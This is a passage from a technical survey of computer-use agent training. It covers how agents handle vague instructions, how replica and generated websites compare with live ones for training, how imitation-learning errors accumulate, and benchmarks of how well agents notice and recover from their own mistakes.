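In the flight booking, "mid-March, not too early" leaves the agent to guess the date and time or ask. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, measured how much this kind of vagueness matters for phone agents. Their test has 240 tasks in 25 apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. For a customer who wants a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice, the levels are:

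- **Detailed:** the full order and every step, including which menu contains the option for no ice.
- **Standard:** the full order without the steps.
- **Incomplete:** "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app."
- **Ambiguous:** "Order a hamburger meal."

If $U$ is the set of things the user wants and $S$ is the set included in the instruction, the gap is $G = U \setminus S$, the things the user wants that are missing from the instruction. For the incomplete instruction above, $G$ contains the drink and the ice, so an agent that asks only about the drink fills half of the gap.

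AutoGLM, a model fine-tuned to operate phones, completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. It could not ask the user questions. Mobile-Agent-v2, which runs on GPT-4o and also can't ask questions, fell to zero on ambiguous instructions too.

The zeros are partly due to the test's design. Sun and colleagues made the unstated preferences differ from the app's defaults so that an agent couldn't succeed by accepting whatever the app had already selected. This is a good way to find out whether an agent asks, but many real customers who order a burger meal would be happy with the default drink. An agent that guesses should therefore sometimes succeed in everyday use.

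Asking questions restored some of the lost performance. Fairy, a system that combines GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash and can ask the user questions, completed 26.2% of the tasks that had incomplete instructions. When Sun and colleagues reran the completed tasks with questions disabled, Fairy failed all of them, though it still met 23.8% of the individual requirements by guessing.

Agents that could ask questions still did not ask enough. Fairy filled only 17.7% of the gap on average. UI-TARS 7B filled 12.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B 2.4%, although both had an action for asking. Sun and colleagues did not test whether training on complete instructions causes this, but behaviour cloning on demonstrations that contain no questions would naturally lead to it.

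Their simulated user, played by GPT-5, is also easier to consult than a person. It has a list of the correct preferences and gives the relevant one whenever the agent asks a proper question. A real user may not have thought about the ice, or may have put the phone away and miss the question.

Li and colleagues found that requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help. Its completion of rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On the replica sites, completion with the original instructions fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user answered with wishes that weren't in the task. Showing the agent the user's profile didn't clearly help either.

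The timing may explain part of the difference from AmbiBench. An agent that must ask before opening the website doesn't yet know what choices it will have to make, whereas one that has reached the drinks menu knows what to ask. In the main experiment, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

### Uncommon tasks

Requests can also be atypical in what they ask for. Filtering can make some kinds of task scarce in the training data, as it did in Microsoft's training set for the earlier Fara-7B. *Fara-7B* (2025) reports that 35% of attempts at shopping tasks succeeded but only 11% of attempts at flight tasks did, even after a managed browser service had more than tripled both rates. Longer attempts also succeeded less often, and the accepted trajectories averaged 6.9 steps.

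Microsoft built WebTailBench to test types of web tasks that are scarce in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Awadallah and colleagues report two scores on its current version, 1.5. Process success means the agent took the right intermediate steps, and outcome success also requires the final result to be correct. In the table, o3 is an older general model from OpenAI that receives screenshots with clickable elements marked.

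| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench, process | WebTailBench, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 48.8% | 24.1% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% | 32.3% |
| o3 | 79.3% | 55.4% | 69.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4, the teacher | 93.4% | 83.4% | 79.6% | 57.4% |

Fara1.5-9B scores 54 points lower in the last column than in the first, but GPT-5.4 also drops, by 36 points, so much of the fall must come from harder tasks or stricter scoring rather than from the tasks being uncommon. WebVoyager uses a single GPT-4o judge, while WebTailBench uses a rubric written for each task and a multi-stage judge.

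WebTailBench v1.5 also has no simulated user. When Fara1.5 asks a question, the reply is a fixed instruction to continue without inventing information or taking an irreversible step, so an agent trained to consult the user can't benefit from the answer. The judge gives no credit for asking, but it accepts stopping where the agent would need information it doesn't have.

Comparing agents on the same test avoids some of these problems. Fara1.5-9B trails its teacher by 7 points on WebVoyager, 20 on Online-Mind2Web and 25 on WebTailBench's outcome score. The uneven gap could mean that the student learned common tasks better than uncommon ones, but a smaller model may fall further behind on any difficult task.

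The comparison with o3 is harder to explain by difficulty alone. Fara1.5-9B beats o3 by 7 points on WebVoyager and 8 on Online-Mind2Web, but trails it by 5 points on WebTailBench's process score and 3 on its outcome score. We would expect this pattern if training on generated demonstrations had helped most with familiar kinds of task. But the reversal is small, o3 had no option to ask questions, unlike Fara1.5-9B, and o4-mini, a related OpenAI model, did part of the judging.

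## How replica and generated interfaces differ from live ones

An agent can also train on an interface that differs from the one its users face. Microsoft's Fara1.5 trained mostly on live websites and used replicas for steps such as sending an email. Other developers train mostly away from the live web, because sites block automated visitors, respond slowly and change between training runs. The substitutes range from a working copy of a site to a picture of what the next screen might look like.

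### Four substitutes for a live site

To build a replica, Awadallah and colleagues at Microsoft first record people using the real application. GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, turns the recordings into a specification and then into a working site with a database. A script fills the database with the records of an invented user, such as the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm. The first version usually has dead buttons and misses edge cases. After three to five rounds of human review, the replica behaves as the site did in the recordings. But if nobody in the recordings mistyped a password, the replica could match them and still have no response to a wrong password.

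Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, automate the whole process with a system called VeriEnv. GPT-5.2 writes the code and database for a copy of a site from screenshots, then tests the copy in a browser and fixes what fails. Each site takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average, including the tasks. The system failed on 39 of 136 sites, often because the copy had no working start-up script. Reviewers found that functions such as signing up and filtering worked about 90% of the time on the finished copies. Search was the least reliable, at 81%.

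*WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) caches live sites by recording all the traffic between a browser and a site while an agent carries out a task. When another agent's browser sends the same request, the software replays the stored response. Timestamps and session tokens make each visit's requests slightly different, so the software identifies which parts to ignore for each site. The cached pages look like the originals, but the cache covers only what the first agent requested. If that agent never opened the baggage menu on an airline's site, the menu may not work. Kar and colleagues also kept only the 15,600 sessions in which an agent could complete the task from the cache.

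A language model can replace the site altogether by generating the next page from the current page and the agent's action. *ADVSIM2REAL* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses one such model, WebWorld-14B, which learned from real web sessions. It can respond to any action on any site, including sites nobody has built. But it has no database, so a name typed on the first page appears on the fourth only if the model copies it there. It also describes pages in text, without icons or images.

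Other systems use image models to draw the next screen. In *AutoGUIWorld* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a planner writes out all the actions for a task and their visible effects, and an image generator edits the screenshot one step at a time. Another model marks where to click. For phone screens, *Imagine to Act* (Ning, Niu and colleagues, 2026) first trained an image editor on pairs of real screenshots from before and after an action, because an editor without this training did not capture how apps change.

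| Substitute | Source of the next screen | Main strength | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt site | Code and a database | Saves changes and allows exact checks | Features that nobody recorded or programmed |
| Cached pages | Stored responses | Original look and content | Unvisited pages and later updates |
| Language model | Predicted text | Responds to any action | Images, layout and reliable memory |
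| Image model | An edited screenshot | Visual detail | Hidden state and reliable effects of actions |

### Hidden server behaviour

The result of a click often depends on things that the agent can't see, such as how many seats are left on a flight. As before, let $s_t$ be the full state, $o_t$ the visible screen, $h_t$ the history and $a_t$ the action. The probability of each possible next screen is then

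$$P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=\sum_{s_t,\,s_{t+1}}P(s_t\mid h_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of each hidden state given the session so far, the second is the server's response, and the third is how the new state appears on the screen. A rebuilt site has code for the last two. Language and image models predict the left-hand side directly, without tracking a hidden state.

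Replica and generated interfaces can leave out rare events that occur on live ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a real airline's site shows a sold-out message 3% of the time when a traveller clicks "Continue", because the last seat has gone. A model that always produces the most likely next page would never show that message, and neither would a replica whose flights never fill up. In AutoGUIWorld, the planner sets the result of every action in advance, so a seat can sell out only if the plan includes it. The released data contain no recorded obstacles, and under 1% of the desktop sessions end in failure.

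Besides its cached pages, Weblica has websites generated by the coding agent Claude Code. These sites have no server, and the browser stores data such as the contents of a shopping cart. An agent can therefore practise filling a cart, but no other customer can buy the item first.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured how much fidelity a simulator loses when it ignores the server's records. They simulated generated sites in several ways and scored how closely each simulation matched a reference run. A simulator that never saved anything to the database scored 71.5%. Having a language model work out the result of every step raised the score to 97.1% but used about 22,400 tokens per session. Their own simulator calls a model only when an action should save something, such as submitting an order, and checks the proposed change against the database's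 rules. It scored 96.3% with 3,900 tokens. These scores measure fidelity to a generated site, which may differ from a real bank or shop.

Replicas have a clear advantage for tasks that require a login, because the developer controls the accounts. Login worked in 95% of human checks on VeriEnv's copies. But a working password form doesn't reproduce a code sent to the user's phone, or a session that expired the week before, as in the flight booking.

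### Appearance, delay and change over time

Awadallah and colleagues list layout variations, advertisements, delay and changing content as differences between their replicas and live sites.

Coding agents tend to produce sites that look alike, so layout needs deliberate attention. To address this, Kar and colleagues assigned each generated site one of 1,160 subjects, such as aviation or a yoga studio, and one of 961 visual styles.

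AutoGUIWorld's images are varied and fairly realistic, judged one at a time. Yang and colleagues measured the distance $D$ between collections of screenshots, based on how a vision model represents them, and calculated

$$\rho=\frac{D(\text{generated},\ \text{real})}{\text{median } D \text{ between two real collections}}$$

The distance between the generated screens and a real collection, scaled so that 1 is the typical distance between real collections, ranged from 0.59 on macOS to 1.24 on Ubuntu. A simple classifier could recognise the generated screens almost perfectly, but it could also tell most of the real collections apart. Interactive elements covered 10% to 77% more of the screen than in the real collection used for comparison. These measurements don't test whether a click leads to the correct screen.

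Generated sites are much faster than live ones. Kar and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from about 1.5 seconds to 50–150 milliseconds, partly by skipping animations, which made training 30–40% faster overall. But faster pages also give the agent little practice at waiting for a half-loaded page, unless the developer injects network faults. Generated sites also lack advertisements unless someone programs them, although a cached page may still have the ones from the day it was recorded.

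Replicas, caches and tasks also go out of date. Chae and colleagues took their screenshots from Mind2Web, a dataset published in 2023, so some of their copies may show designs that the real sites have since replaced. Microsoft had to refresh 270 tasks in WebTailBench, partly because the dates in them had passed.

Varying the appearance of screens in training may help an agent cope with redesigns. Ning and colleagues use their image editor to give real screenshots new colours and themes, keeping the layout and text so that the correct action stays the same. This could prepare an agent for a new colour scheme, but not for a button that has moved. A direct test would be to train an agent on one version of a site and evaluate it on a later redesign.

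### Microsoft's transfer experiment

Awadallah and colleagues tested whether training on replicas helps on live websites. They built replicas of four sites from the WebVoyager test (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub) and generated demonstrations on them with their usual pipeline. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on these demonstrations and a small amount of data from unrelated sites. They trained a control model on only the data from unrelated sites. Both models attempted WebVoyager's tasks on the four live sites.

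| Model | Allrecipes | Apple | Hugging Face | GitHub | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 87.5% | 68.8% | 59.5% | 75.6% | 73.4% |
| Control data plus replicas | 92.5% | 81.3% | 73.0% | 85.4% | 83.4% |
| Fara1.5-9B, full training mix | 96.7% | 85.4% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 89.8% |

Success rose on all four sites, so the model learned something on the replicas that carried over to the real ones. WebVoyager averages about 43 tasks per site, so the combined gain of 10 points is roughly 17 tasks. The gain on Allrecipes is only about two tasks.

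The experiment does not measure how much worse replicas are than live sites for training. That would require a third model, trained on as many demonstrations as the replica-trained model but from the four live sites. Fara1.5-9B is not an equivalent comparison because it was trained on a far larger mix of mostly live data, so its 6.4-point lead could come from the quantity of data, the live sites or both. The replica-trained model also had more data than the control, in addition to more relevant data, so some of its gain might have come from extra training on any websites.

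Microsoft most needs replicas of sites that are behind a login, such as a person's email and calendar. These four sites are not among them, since anyone can read a recipe or browse GitHub. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well practice on the email replica prepares an agent for a real inbox.

Microsoft also tested transfer in the opposite direction. The older Fara-7B, which was trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of held-out tasks on the six replicas of login-gated applications. Its highest completion rate was 34.3%, in the scheduling application, and it completed 11.5% of tasks in the application for machine-learning experiments. Fara1.5-9B, which was trained on these replicas, completed 71.8% of the held-out tasks, and its teacher model, GPT-5.4, completed 79.4%.

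Awadallah and colleagues conclude that skills from the open web are hard to transfer to gated applications. But Microsoft had trained Fara-7B always to stop before an irreversible step, and some of the replica tasks require one, such as sending an email, so the agent may have failed some tasks out of caution rather than unfamiliarity with the interface. Fara-7B was also weak on live sites. The difference between open and gated interfaces probably explains only part of its low score.

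### Other transfer results on live sites

Chae and colleagues tested how two small models transferred to websites they had never practised on. The models attempted tasks on 97 rebuilt sites and then trained on their own successful attempts. The researchers excluded from training any site that appeared in the tests. They tested the models on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena with mock sites, and on the live Online-Mind2Web, reduced from 300 tasks to 220 because some sites blocked agents.

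| Model | WebArena-Lite, before | WebArena-Lite, after | Live sites, before | Live sites, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.9% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 24.5% |

The improvement was slightly larger on live sites than on mock ones, but both models started from very low scores, and some of what they learned may have been general, such as writing actions in the right format. Chae and colleagues argue that the sim-to-real gap is much smaller on the web than in robotics if the copy reproduces the site's functions faithfully. This is plausible, since a copied button can do exactly what the original does. But they did not train a comparison model on the live sites, so their results don't measure the gap.

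Kar and colleagues compared cached pages with generated sites as training environments. They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate successful runs of a larger model, then used reinforcement learning to train it on either cached pages or generated sites. All three of their tests use live sites, and one of them, DeepShop, consists of shopping tasks.

| Practice environment | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench | DeepShop |
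|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.6% | 21.8% | 24.1% |
| Cached pages | 35.3% | 30.2% | 35.8% |
| Generated sites | 39.2% | 33.5% | 34.2% |

The generated sites did better than the cache on two of the three tests, although none of their content was real. Reinforcement learning depends on trial and error, and a generated site can respond when an agent's mistake leads to a page that a cache hasn't stored. The cache's small lead on DeepShop is within the normal variation between runs.

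The generated sites also had an advantage on Online-Mind2Web, because Kar and colleagues chose which skills the sites should teach by analysing a model's attempts at that test's own tasks. Some of the improvement over the original model came from the imitation stage, which probably used live sites, since timeouts and changed pages spoiled some of the runs. The table is therefore better evidence of how caching compares with generation than of how far an agent can get without the live web.

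### Broken sites and predicted pages

Generated websites can look convincing and still not work. Zhang and colleagues examined 500 of them before any repairs and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. Agents could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. Placeholder text and badly formatted prices were common but often harmless. Missing buttons and unreachable forms were rarer but more harmful, because reinforcement learning then penalises the agent for failing an impossible task. After automated checks and repairs, 94.8% of the tasks were possible.

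They then trained a very small model, with under 10 million parameters, by reinforcement learning on generated sites and tested it on three outside benchmarks:

| Training | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

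The full method gained 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points over unrepaired sites on the three benchmarks. A large share of these gains came from rewarding partial progress, particularly on WebArena. The benchmarks are also simulated, so these results show transfer from one simulation to another.

The program that checks whether a task succeeded may also be wrong. Reviewers of VeriEnv's copies found that 90% of the tasks were possible, but the checking programs were right only 76% of the time. Most of the errors occurred when a reset filled the database with different data, and rerunning the checking program could correct them.

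Pages predicted by a language model can also teach useful skills. In *ADVSIM2REAL*, one model invents tasks and a 4-billion-parameter agent attempts them inside WebWorld-14B. If the agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, the model that invented the task receives a reward based on

$$q(p)=1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

This is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Group-based reinforcement learning needs tasks with mixed results, so the reward keeps tasks at a useful difficulty as the agent improves.

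Hashmi and colleagues then tested the agent on ordinary form-filling tasks in Chromium, a real browser, instead of on pages predicted by a model. The share of correctly submitted forms rose from 25.56% to 44.44%, so what the agent had learned from predicted pages still worked in a real browser. But the forms came from the benchmark, not live websites, and each page contained all the information needed to fill it in. A third of the 150 tasks were close variants of eight originals.

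Agents can score much higher in the simulator than in the browser. A language-model judge accepted 74.9% of the original agent's attempts in the simulator, but the agent submitted only 25.56% of the forms correctly in the browser. The browser test used a strict program instead of a judge, so the simulated pages may account for only part of the difference.

### Training on generated screens

AutoGUIWorld's 79,266 training steps improved Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model, on four tests in real software. Tasks in the Chrome browser were a striking exception:

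| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Ubuntu) | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| macOSWorld | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 14.0% | 32.2% |
| Chrome tasks in OSWorld | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Chrome tasks in Windows Agent Arena | 11.2% | 0.0% |

Chrome supplied 44% of the training steps, so a lack of examples did not cause the decline. One possible explanation is that a website's response depends heavily on a server that the image model has no information about, whereas a desktop program's menus are more predictable. Another is that imitation overwrote browsing skills the model already had.

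Much of the improvement elsewhere may have come from learning to locate elements on the screen, a skill that doesn't depend on what happens after a click. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill on single screenshots, rose from 31.7% to 57.1%.

An automated check of 42,526 desktop steps found that the next image did not match the action in 3.04% of them. The errors that remained after other faulty steps were removed mostly involved typing, dragging, scrolling and keyboard commands, and some images contained invented document text. If mismatches were independent, the chance of at least one in a 12-step session would be

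$$1-(1-0.0304)^{12}\approx 31\%$$

Yang and colleagues filter out steps that fail their checks, but the calculation shows why long sessions are difficult for image models. Each image builds on the last, so an error can also carry into later steps.

Ning and colleagues trained phone agents from three sizes of Qwen3-VL, using images produced by their image editor. The success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 22.6% to 31.6% for the smallest model and from 39.4% to 43.8% for the largest. The agents' training data included no real trajectories, but the image editor was itself trained on real phone sessions.

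Their scores on recorded sessions were mixed. On the harder set, the middle-sized model chose the recorded step 44.2% of the time after training, down from 57.1%. Agents lose points on such a test for taking a different route that also works, so a model can score lower and still do better on whole tasks. But the model also became less accurate at locating the right element on that set, which is harder to explain this way.

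### More sites or more demonstrations per site

Awadallah and colleagues state that variety in environments matters more than the volume of data. There is good reason to expect this, since a thousand more demonstrations on one airline's site might include some unusual routes through it but can't teach an agent to use a kind of date picker that the site doesn't have. Even so, Microsoft built only six replicas to train Fara1.5 and focused on making them detailed, while Kar and colleagues generated more than 2,500 simpler sites.

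VeriEnv provides some evidence that training on a wider variety of sites helps, because its agents generally improved as Chae and colleagues added sites. But each site came with about 50 tasks, so the number of tasks grew too. A fair comparison would keep the total number of demonstrations constant, for example by training one agent on 500 demonstrations from each of 20 sites and another on five from each of 2,000.

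Adding sites from a single generator doesn't expose an agent to situations that the generator never produces. If the coding agent that builds the sites never writes a login that expires, the agent being trained can practise on thousands of them without encountering one. Live sites and real devices do have expiring logins, but practising on them brings back the blocking, delays and irreversible actions that led developers to build substitutes.

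## Mistakes the agent makes itself and whether it recovers

An agent's own mistake can put it in an atypical state, even on a perfect replica of the real site. If it picks 14 April instead of 14 March when booking a flight to Denver, every later page shows fares and seats that weren't in any demonstration of that booking. The booking can still succeed if the agent notices the wrong month and changes it before paying.

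### How errors accumulate

Behaviour cloning trains an agent only on situations the demonstrator reached. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can harm performance. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the agent's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator reaches.

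The chance that the agent departs from the demonstrator's path at least once is then at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case it never gets back and every remaining step costs 1, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy. With an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 0.4 for a 20-step task and 40 for a 200-step task, so ten times the length allows a hundred times the cost.

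*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some problems do show this quadratic growth. But the bound describes the worst case, in which every departure is permanent and even harmless differences count as errors. For a user who only cares whether the right booking exists, the total loss can't exceed 1, and the extra chance of failure is at most $T\epsilon$.

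A simpler model gives actual success rates. Suppose the agent makes an error with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the other steps, and immediately repairs a share $r$ of its errors. If any unrepaired error ruins the task, the chance of success is

$$\bigl[1-p(1-r)\bigr]^T$$

With a 2% chance of error per step, the results are:

| Steps in the task | No errors repaired | Half repaired | 90% repaired |
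|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 5% | 55% |

Repairs make little difference to a 15-step task but determine whether a 300-step one succeeds. Long tasks are no longer unusual in tests. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical OSWorld 2.0 task at more than 300 tool calls. The model underestimates the success rate by assuming that every unrepaired error is fatal, but overestimates it by assuming that repairs take no extra steps and that one error doesn't make the next more likely.

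### DAgger's remedy

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects examples in the situations that the learner itself reaches. It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The trained agent then attempts the task, and the demonstrator labels each situation the agent reaches with the correct action. The agent retrains on all the data collected so far, including the original demonstrations, and the cycle repeats. If the agent opens April in the date picker, the next version trains on an example of going back to March.

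PC Agent-E, the Windows agent trained on 312 human recordings, did nearly the opposite, using a model to propose actions in situations that people had reached. This adds alternative actions along a good route, but no examples from situations the agent reached through its own mistakes.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much harm one wrong action can do. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the task if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. With enough rounds of training, one of the resulting policies satisfies

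$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the situations collected over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. Opening the wrong menu costs a step or two, so $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. Overwriting the only copy of a file could cost as much as the whole remaining task, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation.

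A teacher model can label thousands of screens faster than a person can. However, the theory assumes that the demonstrator's labels are correct, and a teacher model that takes over on the April page may also miss that the month is wrong.

### When imitation avoids the growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that quadratic growth is not inevitable even without DAgger. They analysed behaviour cloning with its usual objective, the log probability of the recorded actions. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the model is able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

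$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ stands for reward instead of cost, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $R$ is the largest total reward for a task, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. If success earns 1 and failure 0, then $R=1$ and the length of the task doesn't appear. The model must also use the same parameters at every step, as current agents do, because otherwise $|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the task.

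The older argument starts from a per-step error rate and adds it up over the task. Foster and colleagues instead use the number of demonstrations to bound the chance that the agent departs from the demonstrator at least once in a session. Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. The gap between agent and demonstrator did not grow with session length for a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did grow in a task about closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complicated policy.

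Agents trained on generated demonstrations often don't meet these conditions. A small student may be unable to represent its teacher's policy, and the resulting error can again grow with task length. Teacher models usually choose actions with some randomness, and the guarantee is then weaker because the gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. The theory also assumes that the demonstrations come from the environment where the agent will act. Training on replica sites breaks this assumption, and so does discarding sessions in which something went wrong.

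Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is only that the student will do nearly as well as its teacher. If the teacher rarely detects its own mistakes, the student can meet that guarantee and still rarely detect its own.

### Starting agents from real mistakes

The most direct test of recovery is to put an agent in the middle of a failing attempt and let it continue. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba Cloud built such a test, GUI-RobustEval, in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*. They collected failed OSWorld attempts by 12 agents, and experts identified the action where each attempt first went wrong. In one attempt, the agent had to save a report to the desktop but saved it to the home folder because it assumed the terminal was already in the desktop folder.

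The experts removed any earlier unrelated mistakes. Software then replays the attempt up to a chosen number of steps after the error, called the depth. The agent being tested continues from there and is given the history as if it were its own. The test has 1,216 cases at depths 0, 1, 3 and 5. A language model judges from the agent's first written thought whether the agent noticed the error, and its judgments matched those of people in at least 96% of a sample.

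| Agent | Training data | Success, depth 0 | Success, depth 1 | Success, depth 5 | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | Undisclosed | 23.4% | 16.5% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | In-house | 55.1% | 46.1% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | In-house | 39.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | Human recordings with Claude's reasoning | 40.7% | 30.3% | 19.0% | 46.3% |
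| OpenCUA-32B | Human recordings with Claude's reasoning | 45.5% | 37.2% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| RoTS-7B | Generated, with recoveries | 43.5% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 51.9% |
| RoTS-32B | Generated, with recoveries | 49.7% | 41.8% | 33.2% | 58.8% |

Every agent did worse the later it took over. Bu and colleagues suggest that each step takes the machine further from the goal, and that the agent is misled by the history of mistaken actions. The tasks are also hard, since at least one agent had failed each of them. In the experiments, depth 0 includes only correct steps, although the paper elsewhere describes it as ending just after the mistake. If it includes only correct steps, even the best agent in the table failed 45% of the tasks when it took over before any mistake, and the drop in score from depth 0 measures recovery better than the final score does.

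Noticing an error was not enough to fix it. GPT 5.1 noticed about a third of the errors whether it worked alone or had a separate model, Jedi-7B, find the elements to click, but at depth 5 it completed 11.2% of the tasks alone and 29.1% with Jedi-7B.

Recovery also depended on the kind of mistake. Agents completed the task after 45.4% of typing errors and 43.1% of clicks on the wrong element, but after only 12.7% of errors in which the earlier agent had worked on the wrong file, cell or slide. A correctly formatted chart on the wrong slide looks fine, so this kind of error can be harder to notice than a wrong click, which often produces a visibly wrong screen. The lowest rate, 11.1%, was for failing to stop when the task was finished or impossible, but only 13 of the original attempts had this error.

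### Errors that stay hidden

Errors can go unnoticed for longer than five steps. In longer tasks that Hu and colleagues studied, the median gap between a mistake and the first sign of it was 17 steps. In one task, a user asked for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. Kimi-K3, a general model, failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on without it. The error became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

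The CUA-Recovery test has 2,250 such states from 100 tasks. The agent being tested takes over at most 25 steps after the mistake. It sees only the 20 most recent screenshots, which may not include the one where the mistake happened. The states come from the failures of six agents. Four were general models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The other two were OpenCUA-72B, trained mostly on human recordings, and EvoCUA-32B, trained mostly on its own attempts at synthetic tasks.

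No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any depth, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks when given three attempts from the same state. General ability did not guarantee recovery. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the tasks in MyPCBench, the benchmark from which Hu and colleagues built theirs, but it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed attempts, so it would rarely correct them. The two figures come from different tasks, however, and the failed attempts are naturally the ones that Kimi-K3 found hard.

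### Asking an agent to undo its mistake

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of recovery, in which the agent must restore a particular earlier state. Its test, RETRACE, begins with a task the agent has completed. The researchers replay the agent's actions three times and keep the run only if it succeeds every time. They then return to a point in the middle of the run and have the same model deliberately go wrong, usually for one step, or for five in a longer version.

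The agent gets a limited number of steps to recover. Software then replays the rest of the original successful run. Recovery counts only if the replayed actions still complete the task and the restored screen nearly matches the original. The replay catches changes that a screenshot can't show, such as an altered configuration file.

When the agent simply continued with the task and received no instruction to recover, it seldom restored the earlier state:

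| Agent | Training | Restored within 2 steps | Restored within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model, data undisclosed | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | General model, data undisclosed | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General model, no specialised computer-use training | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised, in-house data | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | Specialised, mostly its own attempts | 0.9% | 1.4% |

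Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have neither the tendency nor the ability to recover on their own. But the test probably understates what the agents can do. An agent that closes a menu it opened by mistake and then continues the task has recovered in the ordinary sense, but by the time its steps run out, it has left the state it was supposed to restore. This could explain why the three general models scored lower with more steps. An agent can also fix a mistake without returning to the earlier state, for example by typing the correct value over the wrong one.

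The recovery rate rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the Linux and Windows tests when the researchers told the agents to restore the earlier state and showed them a screenshot of it. The three general models gained the most, so they can undo some mistakes that they leave uncorrected during ordinary work.

EvoCUA remained poor at restoring states even with instructions. Across several settings for randomness and output length, it completed 0% to 4.4% of one-step recoveries on OSWorld and 14% to 20% on Windows. Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on runs that only move towards the goal may weaken an agent's ability to go back. This is plausible, but they did not test the model that EvoCUA started from, so they can't show that training weakened this ability. UI-TARS, also a specialised agent, restored 27% to 32% of the one-step cases on OSWorld when asked. EvoCUA's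 preference pairs did include states just after a mistake, but they trained it to examine the screen rather than undo the last action.

Being able to restore a state would be useful. In 83 tasks that EvoCUA had failed, letting it resume from a point before its error worked better than restarting from the beginning, especially with few retries. But here the researchers restored the state for the agent. When agents had to restore it themselves during ordinary OSWorld tasks, the gains were small or negative. A separate model watched for errors and chose the step to return to:

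| Agent | OSWorld success, normal | OSWorld success, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

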